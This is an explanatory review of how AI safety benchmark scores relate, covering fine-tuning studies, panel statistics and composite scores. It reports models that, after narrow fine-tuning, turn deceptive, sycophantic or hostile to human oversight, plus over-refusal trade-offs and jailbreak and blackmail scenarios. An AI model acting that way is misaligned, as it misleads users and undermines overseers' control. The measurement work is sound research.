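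Small panels of models estimate loadings poorly, so any comparison of loadings must also allow for estimation error. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into random halves and picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half. Even with priors added to stabilise the estimates, those items kept only 68% of their estimated discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Without the priors, they kept 28% and 38%. Random halves do not differ systematically, so a gap of this size between two developers would not be evidence that their loadings differ. Stewart and colleagues chose not to fit separate item parameters for OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11, because such estimates have not been shown to be reliable with so few models.

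## Do the dimensions move together when a model's training changes?

Whether the dimensions move together depends on the training. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) tends to make a model worse on many safety dimensions at once if the data contain bad advice or bad behaviour. In one study, training on people's preferences improved one dimension and worsened three others.

Scores on different dimensions may correlate across a panel of models only because some developers spend more on safety than others. Suppose developers' safety budgets account for half the variance in refusal scores and half the variance in privacy scores, and nothing else links the two. The scores will correlate at 0.5, but training one model to refuse more would not change its privacy score.

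A more direct test is to change one model's training and score it on every dimension before and after. The developer, architecture and original data stay the same, so they cannot explain a change in the scores. But any further training can change a model's scores, so a careful study also trains a second copy on harmless data of the same kind for comparison.

### Preference training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small models (1.4 to 7 billion parameters) on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. Their reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had two stages. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred replies, and then one of two algorithms, PPO or DPO, trained it to favour them over rejected ones. The changes below are averages over the four models and both algorithms.

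| Dimension | What the test counts | Change after RLHF | When most of it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | wrong actions that the model fails to call wrong | 31% fewer (better) | both stages |
| Stereotype bias | agreement with stereotyped statements | 150% more (worse) | imitation |
| Truthfulness | correct choices on TruthfulQA | 25% fewer (worse) | imitation |
| Privacy | private details revealed | 12% more (worse) | PPO or DPO |
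| Toxicity | toxic continuations of a text | no clear change | |

Much of this pattern could come from the model answering yes more often, rather than from changes in separate traits. On the bias test, the model answers whether it agrees with 1,152 stereotyped statements. On the ethics test, it answers whether 983 actions, all of them wrong, are morally wrong. "Yes" is the bad answer on the first test and the right answer on the second, so answering yes more often would by itself make a model look both more biased and more ethical. The share of yes answers did rise on both tests, from under 40% to over 80% for bias and from 43% to about 61% for ethics.

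Li and colleagues attribute the bias result to a greater inclination to agree with users, but they do not apply this explanation to the ethics result. Adding some morally acceptable actions to the ethics test would show whether the models also got better at recognising wrong ones. They similarly attribute the privacy leaks to a greater readiness to do what users ask. In the privacy test, the user tells the model to protect details such as a phone number, then immediately asks for them outright. The timing fits a single cause less well, because bias rose mainly in the first stage and privacy leaks mainly in the second.

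Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, tried to improve one dimension at a time in AmberChat, a 7-billion-parameter model. They added a fixed vector to the model's internal state instead of retraining it. A vector for truthfulness raised the combined score for true and informative answers from 0.37 to 0.68 and cut toxic replies from 9.2% to 3.6%, but accuracy on a stereotype test fell from 54% to 50%. A vector for fairness raised accuracy on the stereotype test to 58% but lowered the truthfulness score to 0.29.

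The drop from 54% on the stereotype test may mean only that the model got worse at the task, though it looks like a trade-off between truthfulness and fairness. The team had turned the test into a two-way choice, so guessing would score 50%.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a much more uniform kind of change. They fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example telling users to electrocute themselves. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure or when the data presented the insecure code as educational. What the data imply about the writer's intentions may therefore matter.

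Most studies of the effect report a single rate of bad answers, which cannot show which dimensions moved. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately, using 3,202 items from established benchmarks, including HarmBench, TruthfulQA and BBQ. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 flawed datasets, such as insecure code or wrong legal advice, and excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

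shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now misbehaves every time. They also trained control copies on good answers, in nearly all cases to the same prompts. The last column below gives the agreement between human labels and each of the two judge models, measured by Cohen's κ (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

| Behaviour | Average shift, flawed data | Average shift, control data | Judges' agreement with people |
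|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.44, 0.36 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.71, 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.61, 0.57 |
| Hostility to human oversight | 0.232 | 0.002 | 1.00, 0.72 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.51, 0.59 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.53, 0.70 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.61, 0.68 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.30, 0.30 |

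All eight behaviours got worse on average after training on flawed data, and hardly any did in the controls. This is good evidence that one narrow change in training can move many dimensions together.

In a principal component analysis of the shifts, the first component accounts for 77.5% of the variance, and every behaviour loads positively on it. The effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, is 1.63. It would be 1 if the shifts were perfectly correlated across behaviours and 8 if they were uncorrelated.

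The 77.5% is weaker evidence for a common trait than it seems. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average shift before the analysis, leaving only the differences in how the eight models responded to the same data. Ministral 3 14B shifted by 0.565 on average and Qwen3.8 27B by 0.001, possibly because the fine-tuning method barely reached parts of the second model. A model that learns more from any training will shift more on every behaviour, so the component may largely measure how much each model learned.

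Deception dominates the second component and weapons help the third. Deception also moved largely on its own in Gemma 4 31B, where it rose by 12.3 percentage points while hallucination rose by 0.1. Part of the separation could come from consistent scoring errors, since these are the two behaviours on which the judges agreed least with people. (The agreement figures are themselves rough, with about 22 labelled replies per behaviour.)

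How far the damage spreads seems to depend heavily on the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, and counted an increase only if it exceeded the drift caused by benign fine-tuning. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or failure mode. The most useful predictor of whether a particular failure would appear was the dataset's strongest push towards any failure, even a different one.

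That result supports a shared cause, but only about 22% of the combinations in the test set showed an increase, so most failures did not spread everywhere. All the questions were also multiple-choice with one misaligned option, and a shared format can make different failures look more alike.

### When truthfulness and alignment separate

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that the dimensions moved together much less. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o got worse on all six benchmarks. Only two of the open models consistently got worse on a broad alignment test of 240 unfinished sentences about topics such as violence and power-seeking.

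The open models had two training runs each, or about two dozen in total. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA fell in 13 runs, results on the alignment test got worse in seven, and both happened in five. If the two kinds of damage were unrelated, about four runs would show both by chance, so the overlap is weak evidence of a common cause. However, these counts depend on a significance threshold, and a run with moderate declines on both tests could easily cross it on only one.

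Truthfulness and alignment can also change at different stages of the same training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and measured how well each copy had learned to write insecure code. Loss of truthfulness tended to increase with this skill (an average correlation of 0.62), while damage on the alignment test was almost unrelated to it (0.07) and usually came late. One of the two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant damage on the alignment test. A single measurement at the end of training would not show this difference in timing.

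The pattern depended on the training data. Training on reckless medical advice worsened the alignment scores of all 12 models but the truthfulness of only seven. The alignment test includes questions about human safety, which are close to the subject of the training data, so some of the decline in alignment may reflect the behavior the models were trained to produce rather than a broad change.

### Lost competence and changed refusal

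A general loss of competence can look like broad misalignment. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the Qwen models often answered the safety prompts incoherently, sometimes with a single letter. The judge, Llama Guard, marked many such replies as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful replies from Qwen3 8B rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Its accuracy on the science questions also rose, from 86% to 91%, so checking accuracy on the training task alone would not have revealed the problem.

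A loss of general ability can also make dimensions appear to move in opposite directions. When Qian and colleagues fully fine-tuned AmberChat on truthful answers, the share of its replies that were toxic fell from 9.2% to 0.2%, but its MMLU score fell from 37% to 24%, about what random guessing would score on four-option questions. Toxicity may have fallen because the model could no longer write sensible replies.

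Domingues and colleagues guarded against this by excluding incoherent replies and testing capability separately. For the four behaviours most exposed to the problem, the shift correlated only weakly with the change in capability (−0.27 to −0.04). Lost competence is therefore unlikely to explain most of the joint movement, although it may contribute in Ministral 3 14B, whose capability fell by 6.7 points.

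Changes in refusal can also produce either pattern, because a model that refuses less gets worse harm scores but better over-refusal scores. Weaker refusal cannot fully explain the results of the eight-behaviour study, however, because hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination also got worse, and their rates exclude refusals. Average misbehaviour rose even in two Gemma 3 models that refused slightly more often after training.

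The choice of test can reverse the apparent direction of a change. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts, even though the same judge scored both. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the harmfulness and compliance scores of their smallest model often moved in opposite directions. So two benchmarks may be intended to measure the same thing even if their scores diverge after training.

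### Why the two structures can differ

A factor found within one model's training need not match the one found across models. Similarly, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones because they are more skilled, but each typist will make more errors when typing faster. Neither relationship can be inferred from the other.

Safety scores seem to show a similar difference. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated across the 134 models in the eight-benchmark study, but models trained on flawed data got worse on both HarmBench's direct requests (an average shift of 0.17) and TruthfulQA (0.30). Perhaps developers vary how strictly their models refuse without changing how truthful they are, whereas flawed data damage both. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and scoring. The training study also did not test over-refusal, so it could not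 reproduce the strongest opposition in the cross-model results.

Training experiments can rule out some explanations that correlations cannot. If an intervention reliably changes a model's deception score but not its hallucination score, and both tests can detect a change, then a single trait cannot fully determine both scores. If both scores change, the result is harder to interpret, because one dataset may teach several bad behaviors at once.

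In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, social bias and privacy violations. Methods tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise, so improving a score does not necessarily improve the trait it is supposed to measure. On two larger models, the agents reduced all ten failures together. This is evidence that reducing one failure need not worsen another, but it does not show that the failures share a cause, because the agents were working on all ten.

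A clearer test would be to repair one failure at a time in the same model and score the other nine after each repair. If the ten failures shared a cause, repairing any one should reduce most of the others. If they had separate causes, most of the other scores would stay the same, and if there were a trade-off, some would get worse.

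## How much can a few dozen related models show?

A few dozen related models are enough to show large effects, such as the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but not enough to reliably detect correlations below about 0.4 or determine the exact number of factors. Most evidence on the structure of safety scores comes from correlations across models, so its strength depends on how many models a study includes and how closely they are related.

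### A trade-off that disappeared

*Safety, or Just Capability?* includes an unusually full record of how results changed as the panel of models grew. The rank correlation between R-Judge specificity (accuracy on safe agent records) and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 with the first seven models and +0.02 with 18, so the apparent trade-off between recognising safe behaviour and refusing harmful tasks disappeared in the larger panel.

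The team then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. In a quarter of these sets, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction. Two unrelated scores would produce correlations that large about as often, and one at least as extreme as −0.64 about one time in seven.

The +0.02 is also imprecise, since removing one developer's models can move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39. The larger panel therefore removes the evidence for a trade-off but does not show that the two scores are unrelated.

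The table shows which correlations panels of different sizes can detect if the models are independent. The standard approximation converts a correlation r into w = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. A true correlation has an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level when its w is about 2.8/√(n − 3).

| Models | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.5 | Smallest correlation detected 80% of the time |
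|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 18 | 0.04 to 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.22 to 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 134 | 0.36 to 0.62 | 0.24 |

The team also estimates that a study of 18 models can reliably detect only correlations of 0.62 or more, and has about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. A study that did detect it would overestimate it, because a correlation across 18 models must be at least about 0.47 to reach statistical significance.

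Factors are just as hard to establish with so few models. For the 18 models and five scores, parallel analysis required a first eigenvalue above 2.18. The first eigenvalue was 2.44 on raw scores but 2.04 on ranks, so the rank-based analysis kept no factor. Leaving out Meta's models also changed AgentHarm's loading from 0.33 to −0.10.

### When the larger panel is a different panel

Some correlations change more than small sample size can explain. The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge specificity was 0.85 in the first nine models and 0.16 in all 20. If 0.16 were typical, nine models drawn at random from the 20 would show a correlation of at least 0.85 less than 1% of the time. The first nine were probably an unusual group, so adding the newer models changed the mix of models as well as the sample size.

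The link between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios also weakened, from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40. Among the 19 new models alone, it was +0.07. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the new generation of models may not actually behave differently.

Before collecting the last group of models, the team predicted that the correlation for the full panel would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation fell in that range, but its interval included −0.44. A different mix of developers does not fully explain the weaker correlation, because sets of 21 models with the original mix had a median correlation of −0.17.

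### Models from the same developer

The table above assumes independent models, but models from one developer often share training data and safety training. A second model from the same developer therefore adds less information than one from a new developer.

*OpenGameEval* (2026) measured this resemblance for 13 models on 84 game-programming tasks. About 76% of the variance in ability lay between model families, compared with about 25% when the family labels were shuffled at random. These are capability scores, but safety scores cluster too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared 33 models from seven developers after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores. The share of variance in ranks that lies between developers, estimated by ε², was 0.34 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks. Leaving out one developer at a time gave ranges of 0.27 to 0.39 and 0.41 to 0.69, respectively,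 so no single developer is responsible. The paper does not attribute the differences to developers' choices, since MMLU and GPQA may miss relevant abilities.

For two unrelated benchmarks, the number of independent models that would give equally precise results is roughly

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × s₁ × s₂),

where m is the number of models per developer, and s₁ and s₂ are the shares of variance between developers on the two benchmarks. With 40 models, five from each of eight developers, and shares of 0.5, the effective number is 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 20.

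The same calculation gives a rough figure for the largest safety panel. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list 192 models from 36 developers, including 36 Qwen models, 19 from Mistral and 17 from OpenAI. Because developers differ so much in size, m is the number of models from each model's developer, averaged over all models. This is about 15 for the full list, and would be about 10 for the 134 models in the factor analysis if the excluded models were spread evenly. With shares of 0.34 and 0.57 from the other study, those 134 models are equivalent to just under 50 independent ones.

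Developer labels also miss some of the dependence between models, since the list includes models from Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek that are built on Meta's Llama. Related models still differ, however. In 41 pairs, a 40-item test could not distinguish the two models' abilities, and 24 of these pairs came from a single vendor. Yet the models in a typical pair got different marks on 1,052 of roughly 5,000 items. Some of those differences would also appear if the same model ran twice.

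One remedy is to leave out closely related models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) excludes fine-tuned, merged and distilled models when fitting IRT models, because clusters of similar models could skew the results. This leaves less data, and in safety studies it would remove some of the most interesting comparisons, such as those between two models with the same base but different safety training.

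Resampling by family keeps all the models. An ordinary bootstrap draws models at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original panel, then recalculates the correlation. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The family version draws developers instead of models and includes every model from each developer drawn. Many of these samples will omit any given developer, so if a result depends on one developer, the interval will widen.

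For example, AgentHarm safety and jailbreak resistance have a correlation of 0.72. Nineteen independent models would give an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.9, but resampling developers gives 0.17 to 0.97. This loss of precision can also change whether a result counts as significant. AgentHarm's correlation with jailbreak resistance is 0.59 higher than its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks. The interval for that difference is 0.07 to 1.10 when the team resamples models, but it starts at 0.00 when they resample developers. The intervals from resampling developers are also rough, because there were only eight developers to resample.

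Analysing each developer separately avoids the problem but leaves very little data. Capability and jailbreak resistance correlate at +0.64 among eight OpenAI models and −0.40 among four Mistral models. Ordering four models at random would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.40 three-quarters of the time, so the Mistral result is almost no evidence that the relation differs there.

### When nearly every model passes

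Scores near the ceiling weaken correlations even if two benchmarks measure exactly the same trait. Suppose each benchmark has 100 items and the models differ by the same amount on the trait throughout, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the IRT scale (with discrimination of 1). Only the difficulty of the items changes. The expected correlation between the two benchmarks is

variance of true pass rates / (variance of true pass rates + variance of noise),

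where the noise variance is about p(1 − p)/100 for an average pass rate p.

| Average pass rate | Standard deviation of true pass rates | Standard deviation of noise | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10.5 points | 4.5 points | 0.85 |
| 95% | 2.4 points | 2.2 points | 0.55 |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 1.0 points | 0.2 |

The trait and the models are the same in all three rows, but an analyst who saw only the correlation of 0.2 might conclude that the benchmarks measure different things. With 1,000 items per benchmark, the correlation at a 95% pass rate would rise to about 0.92. Longer tests can therefore help, unless every model passes every item.

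In the jailbreak test in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, half of the models refused every request under one role-play template. In the three-template version of the test, AgentHarm safety correlated at 0.44 with results for that template, and at 0.70 and 0.62 with results for the other two. Having so many perfect scores on one template probably explains part of this gap, though the templates also differ in how they attack. Three of the HELM Safety datasets have average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94, so weak correlations among them would be poor evidence that they measure separate traits.

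Correlations also shrink when the models differ less, as they can in a newer generation. The models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' panel range from one billion to about a trillion parameters, so its correlations may be larger than those among leading models alone.

### Thousands of items, few test-takers

Tests for people usually have far more test-takers than items, but safety benchmarks have far fewer models than items. Spagliardi and colleagues analysed 29 models' answers to the 11,435 items in SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. With that data, a two-parameter IRT model has to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from 29 answers.

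Discrimination is the harder of the two to estimate. Suppose every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the likelihood keeps rising with the estimated discrimination and no finite value is best. If the nearest models are 0.1 above and below the threshold, a discrimination of 10 gives their results a probability of 0.73 each, and a discrimination of 50 gives them 0.99. Perfect splits are common in small panels. For example, an item that only one model fails has a perfect split if that model is the weakest.

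This instability explains the split-half result of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. The AdvBench items that discriminated most in one half of the models kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half, so an item estimated at 5 would typically drop to 1.4. The highest estimates are high partly by chance, and they tend to fall when the same items are estimated on other models.

To correct this, the team added priors, which penalise extreme values of discrimination and difficulty unless the data strongly support them. The priors raised the 28% to 68%, which still means that the first-half values were almost 50% too high. They hardly changed the estimates for most other items. Without priors, most of the fits also failed to converge within the allowed number of steps.

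These errors matter less for factors across benchmarks than for claims about individual items, because a model's ability score on each benchmark combines hundreds of items. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the error in a model's score was at most a quarter of the standard deviation between models. That study would therefore gain little from additional items but a lot from additional unrelated models.

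Preston Botter's *Large Language Model Benchmarks as Measurement Systems* (2026) sets out eight open problems in applying psychometrics to benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues, including Botter, cite three of them as reasons for using simple methods on HarmBench. They reduced the judges' five-point marks to pass or fail because modeling the full scale would require estimating several thresholds per item from the same 81 language models. They also warn that predicting held-out answers well does not prove that such estimates are right, especially when many of the language models are related. A simulation could test this by generating answers from known item parameters and related models, then checking whether the fit recovers the parameters.

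### Which results survive

Large effects that recur across panels remain credible despite all four limits. The clearest example, which other panels also show, is that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to answer fewer harmless ones. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate with the hard subset of OR-Bench at −0.67 to −0.77. Even if the 134 models provided only as much information as 20 independent ones, the 95% interval around −0.67 would run from −0.86 to −0.32. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate with each other at 0.89, and on the same assumption the interval would run from 0.74 to 0.96.

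The rejection of a single factor is nearly as secure. The one-factor model has a misfit of χ² ≈ 290 with 134 language models, and this shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of language models. With 20 independent ones it would still be about 41, above the 31 needed to reject the one-factor model at the 5% level. Stewart and colleagues also rejected a single dimension within HarmBench, using separate data. The third factor is less secure, because the fit criteria give conflicting results about it even with all 134 language models.

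Some correlations with capability are also large enough to trust. WMDP correlated with capability at −0.89 across Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models. Even if those models provided only as much information as 13 independent ones, the 95% interval would be roughly −0.97 to −0.67. R-Judge's official F1 score correlates with MMLU at 0.72 to 0.82 whichever developer's models the team leaves out, and its balanced accuracy correlates at 0.66 to 0.82.

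The link between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance is borderline. Its interval excludes zero when the team resamples developers, but would include zero if both models without AgentHarm scores were very safe.

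## Can the dimensions be averaged into one safety score?

An average of the dimensions can be a useful index if its publisher justifies the weights, but it does not measure a single trait called safety. Low correlations between benchmarks are strong evidence against the claim that a score measures one trait, but they are not a problem for a score meant only to combine several things people care about.

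### Two kinds of composite

In a reflective composite, a common trait causes the scores. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of melancholia, which produces both tiredness and a depressed mood. People with more melancholia should score higher on both, so the two scores should correlate.

In a formative composite, the parts define the whole. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* uses the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up marks from 0 to 2 for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The total can be useful even if these five signs don't correlate.

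Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, describe a thought experiment for telling the two apart. They consider whether every score would change if the underlying variable changed, and whether the underlying variable would change if one score did. For example, people who start to feel healthier will probably rate their health more highly, but they won't necessarily see a doctor less often. A hospital stay, however, can change how healthy they feel.

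Suppose a developer stops a model from revealing personal data, and its scores for truthfulness and bias stay the same. Most people would still call the model safer, which fits the formative reading.

The correlations rule out the reflective reading for the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed. If one trait raised all eight scores, they should all correlate positively, but their average correlation is 0.10 and some pairs are strongly negative. The formative reading is still possible. High correlations would not have proved the reflective reading, because a shared method or similar wording can also produce them, as Kruasom (2026) notes in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*.

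Psychologists disagree about whether formative scores measure anything. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) argue that a set of causes cannot by itself identify a latent variable, so calling it a measurement model is misleading. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) disagree in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*. The dispute matters little for a published safety average, because the average is only a weighted sum. Bollen and Bauldry treat such sums as a separate case, in which the weights are chosen for convenience and are not estimates of causal effects.

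Adding or dropping a part changes what a weighted sum measures. HELM Safety's six risk categories, for example, do not include privacy, so a high score is not evidence that a model protects personal data.

### Which direction counts as safe?

Before averaging the dimensions, the publisher has to decide which end of each scale should score higher. Choosing the directions that make the scores agree most closely can give higher scores to the wrong behaviour.

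Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the hard subset of OR-Bench twice, once with the published scoring directions and once with OR-Bench reversed. Reversing OR-Bench raised the mean correlation from −0.18 to 0.78. They then tested how well 25 items, chosen one at a time based on a model's earlier answers, could reproduce the ranking from the full composite. The rank correlation was 0.79 with the published directions and 0.96 with OR-Bench reversed.

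The reason is that scores pointing in opposite directions partly cancel. For k standardised scores with a mean correlation of r, the variance of their average is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

The average of three standardized scores has a variance of 0.21 when the correlation between them is −0.18, and 0.85 when it is 0.78. The published directions therefore leave much smaller differences between models, which will be harder to detect with a short test.

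Reversing OR-Bench also improved recovery of the average of all eight benchmarks. With 25 random items, recovery rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any of the team's methods for choosing better items achieved.

But the reversed average gives points for refusing harmless requests. Three extreme, invented models show the problem:

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench | Mean as published | Mean with OR-Bench reversed |
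|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only harmful requests | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 | 100 |
| Refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 0 |

The reversed average ranks the useless model first. It measures refusal strictness very well but poorly captures what people want from a safe model. The average that uses the published directions ranks the best model first, although it is less statistically coherent.

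In signal detection terms, adding a harm score to an over-refusal score as published roughly measures discrimination (d′), which is how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Reversing the over-refusal score before adding it roughly measures the criterion, which is how readily the model refuses. The reversed scores agree so well because these models seem to differ mainly in their criterion.

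A formative score should therefore align its parts by what is desirable, even if the correlations between them are then low or negative.

### Choosing the weights

Weighting every benchmark equally is also a choice about how much each dimension counts. Five of the eight benchmarks in the same study test whether models refuse harmful requests, and only one tests truthfulness. An unweighted average would give refusal 62.5% of the total and truthfulness 12.5%, simply because researchers have published more refusal benchmarks.

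Avila and colleagues report that weights make little difference in reflective scores, because the parts correlate so strongly that nearly any weighting ranks people similarly. In formative scores, each part carries separate information, so the weights matter more. Researchers have set these weights by asking people to choose between cases, by estimating them statistically and by using their own judgement.

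A benchmark's influence on the ranking can also differ from its stated weight. HELM Safety weights its five benchmarks equally, but on some of them nearly every model passes nearly every item. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on HarmBench and 4 points on SimpleSafetyTests. A model one standard deviation above average on HarmBench gains 4 points in the overall mean, while the same relative lead on SimpleSafetyTests adds only 0.8, so HarmBench has five times the influence on the ranking. Standardising the scores would remove this imbalance, but it would also magnify trivial differences between near-perfect scores.

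One principled way to choose weights is to estimate the harm a model would do in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* borrows this approach from safety engineering, which defines risk as likelihood times severity. For the likelihood, it multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. These are the results for Claude 3 Haiku:

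| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

(The last column is the product of the published rates. The paper's own column appears to swap violence and sexual content.)

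Violence has the lowest refusal rate, but sexual content accounts for about six times as many unrefused requests. Weighting by severity could change the order again. A failure on self-harm would have to be about 820 times as bad as one on sexual content for the two categories to contribute equally to the score. Multiplying frequency by severity works less well for rare catastrophes, such as help with a biological weapon, because the frequency is tiny, the harm is enormous, and both are uncertain.

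The right weights also depend on what the score is for. The same paper tested how models respond to American teenagers in mental-health conversations. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell below a rating of "good" 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for gpt-5.6-sol, because the paper assumes that far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. But the burden per estimated conversation was higher for claude-sonnet-5 (0.52) than for gpt-5.6-sol (0.34).

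A health authority deciding where to intervene would want the total burden, while a school choosing a model would want the figure per conversation. Both figures are rough because the language model that graded the replies agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled items.

### What benchmark publishers do now

Few publishers provide the information needed to justify a composite score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, which give a minor failure the same weight as a disastrous one. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Just 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

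The problem can therefore arise within a single benchmark, before anyone averages scores across a suite. The review criticises HarmBench for combining very different harms into one attack success rate. The review describes its manual counts as indicative trends, so its exact percentages are uncertain.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds from leading conferences. In 61.2% of them, the developers define the measured concept as a composite of several parts. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring those parts separately, though they accept that combining measures can help when no single one is adequate.

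Only 16.0% of the benchmarks use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offer evidence that they measure what they claim to. These figures describe benchmarking in general, since about 8% of the sample concerns alignment. They also involve some judgement, as two reviewers agreed moderately well on a sample of 46 papers (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

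### Two models with the same average

An average can hide a serious weakness even when every score in it is accurate. Here are two more invented models, scored from 0 to 100:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 80 | 98 |
| Answering harmless requests | 80 | 95 |
| Truthfulness | 80 | 90 |
| Equal treatment of groups | 80 | 92 |
| Protecting private data | 80 | 25 |
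| Mean | 80 | 80 |

Model B is better on four dimensions but fails three-quarters of the privacy tests. Avila and colleagues call this a cancellation effect, because scores on some parts offset an extreme score on another. Doubling the weight on privacy lowers B's average to 71, while doubling the weight on refusing harmful requests raises it to 83. Model A stays at 80 in both cases, so which model ranks first depends on the weights.

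A different formula can limit how far strengths make up for weaknesses. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five scores, is 80 for A and 72 for B. Using the lowest score instead gives 80 for A and 25 for B. This makes severe weaknesses obvious, but it ignores the other four scores and depends heavily on noise in one test.

### One number or a profile?

A single number has advantages. A company buying a model must eventually choose a single model, and a public body may need a simple rule for procurement. Most people will not read a table of ten scores for each of 50 models. Those who do must still weigh the scores against one another, probably less consistently than if they used a published formula. Publishing the weights at least lets other people criticise them.

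Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite score can rank models on overall safety and that this is enough for some purposes. But it cannot show whether one model is safer than another on a particular attribute, which is often what a buyer needs to know. A hospital may care most about privacy and a children's tutoring service about sexual content, so one set of weights cannot suit both.

A single score also encourages developers to work on whichever part is easiest to improve. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model can raise its average by refusing more requests indiscriminately. They recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any total.

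A sensible publisher would report the profile first and calculate any total from it with weights that readers can change. A model that scores at least as well as another on every dimension and better on at least one will have a higher total under any positive weights. For other comparisons, the publisher could report how each model's rank varies under a range of reasonable weights. Buyers can also set minimum scores for individual dimensions before they look at the total. A hospital that required at least 70 for privacy would reject Model B, despite its tie with Model A.
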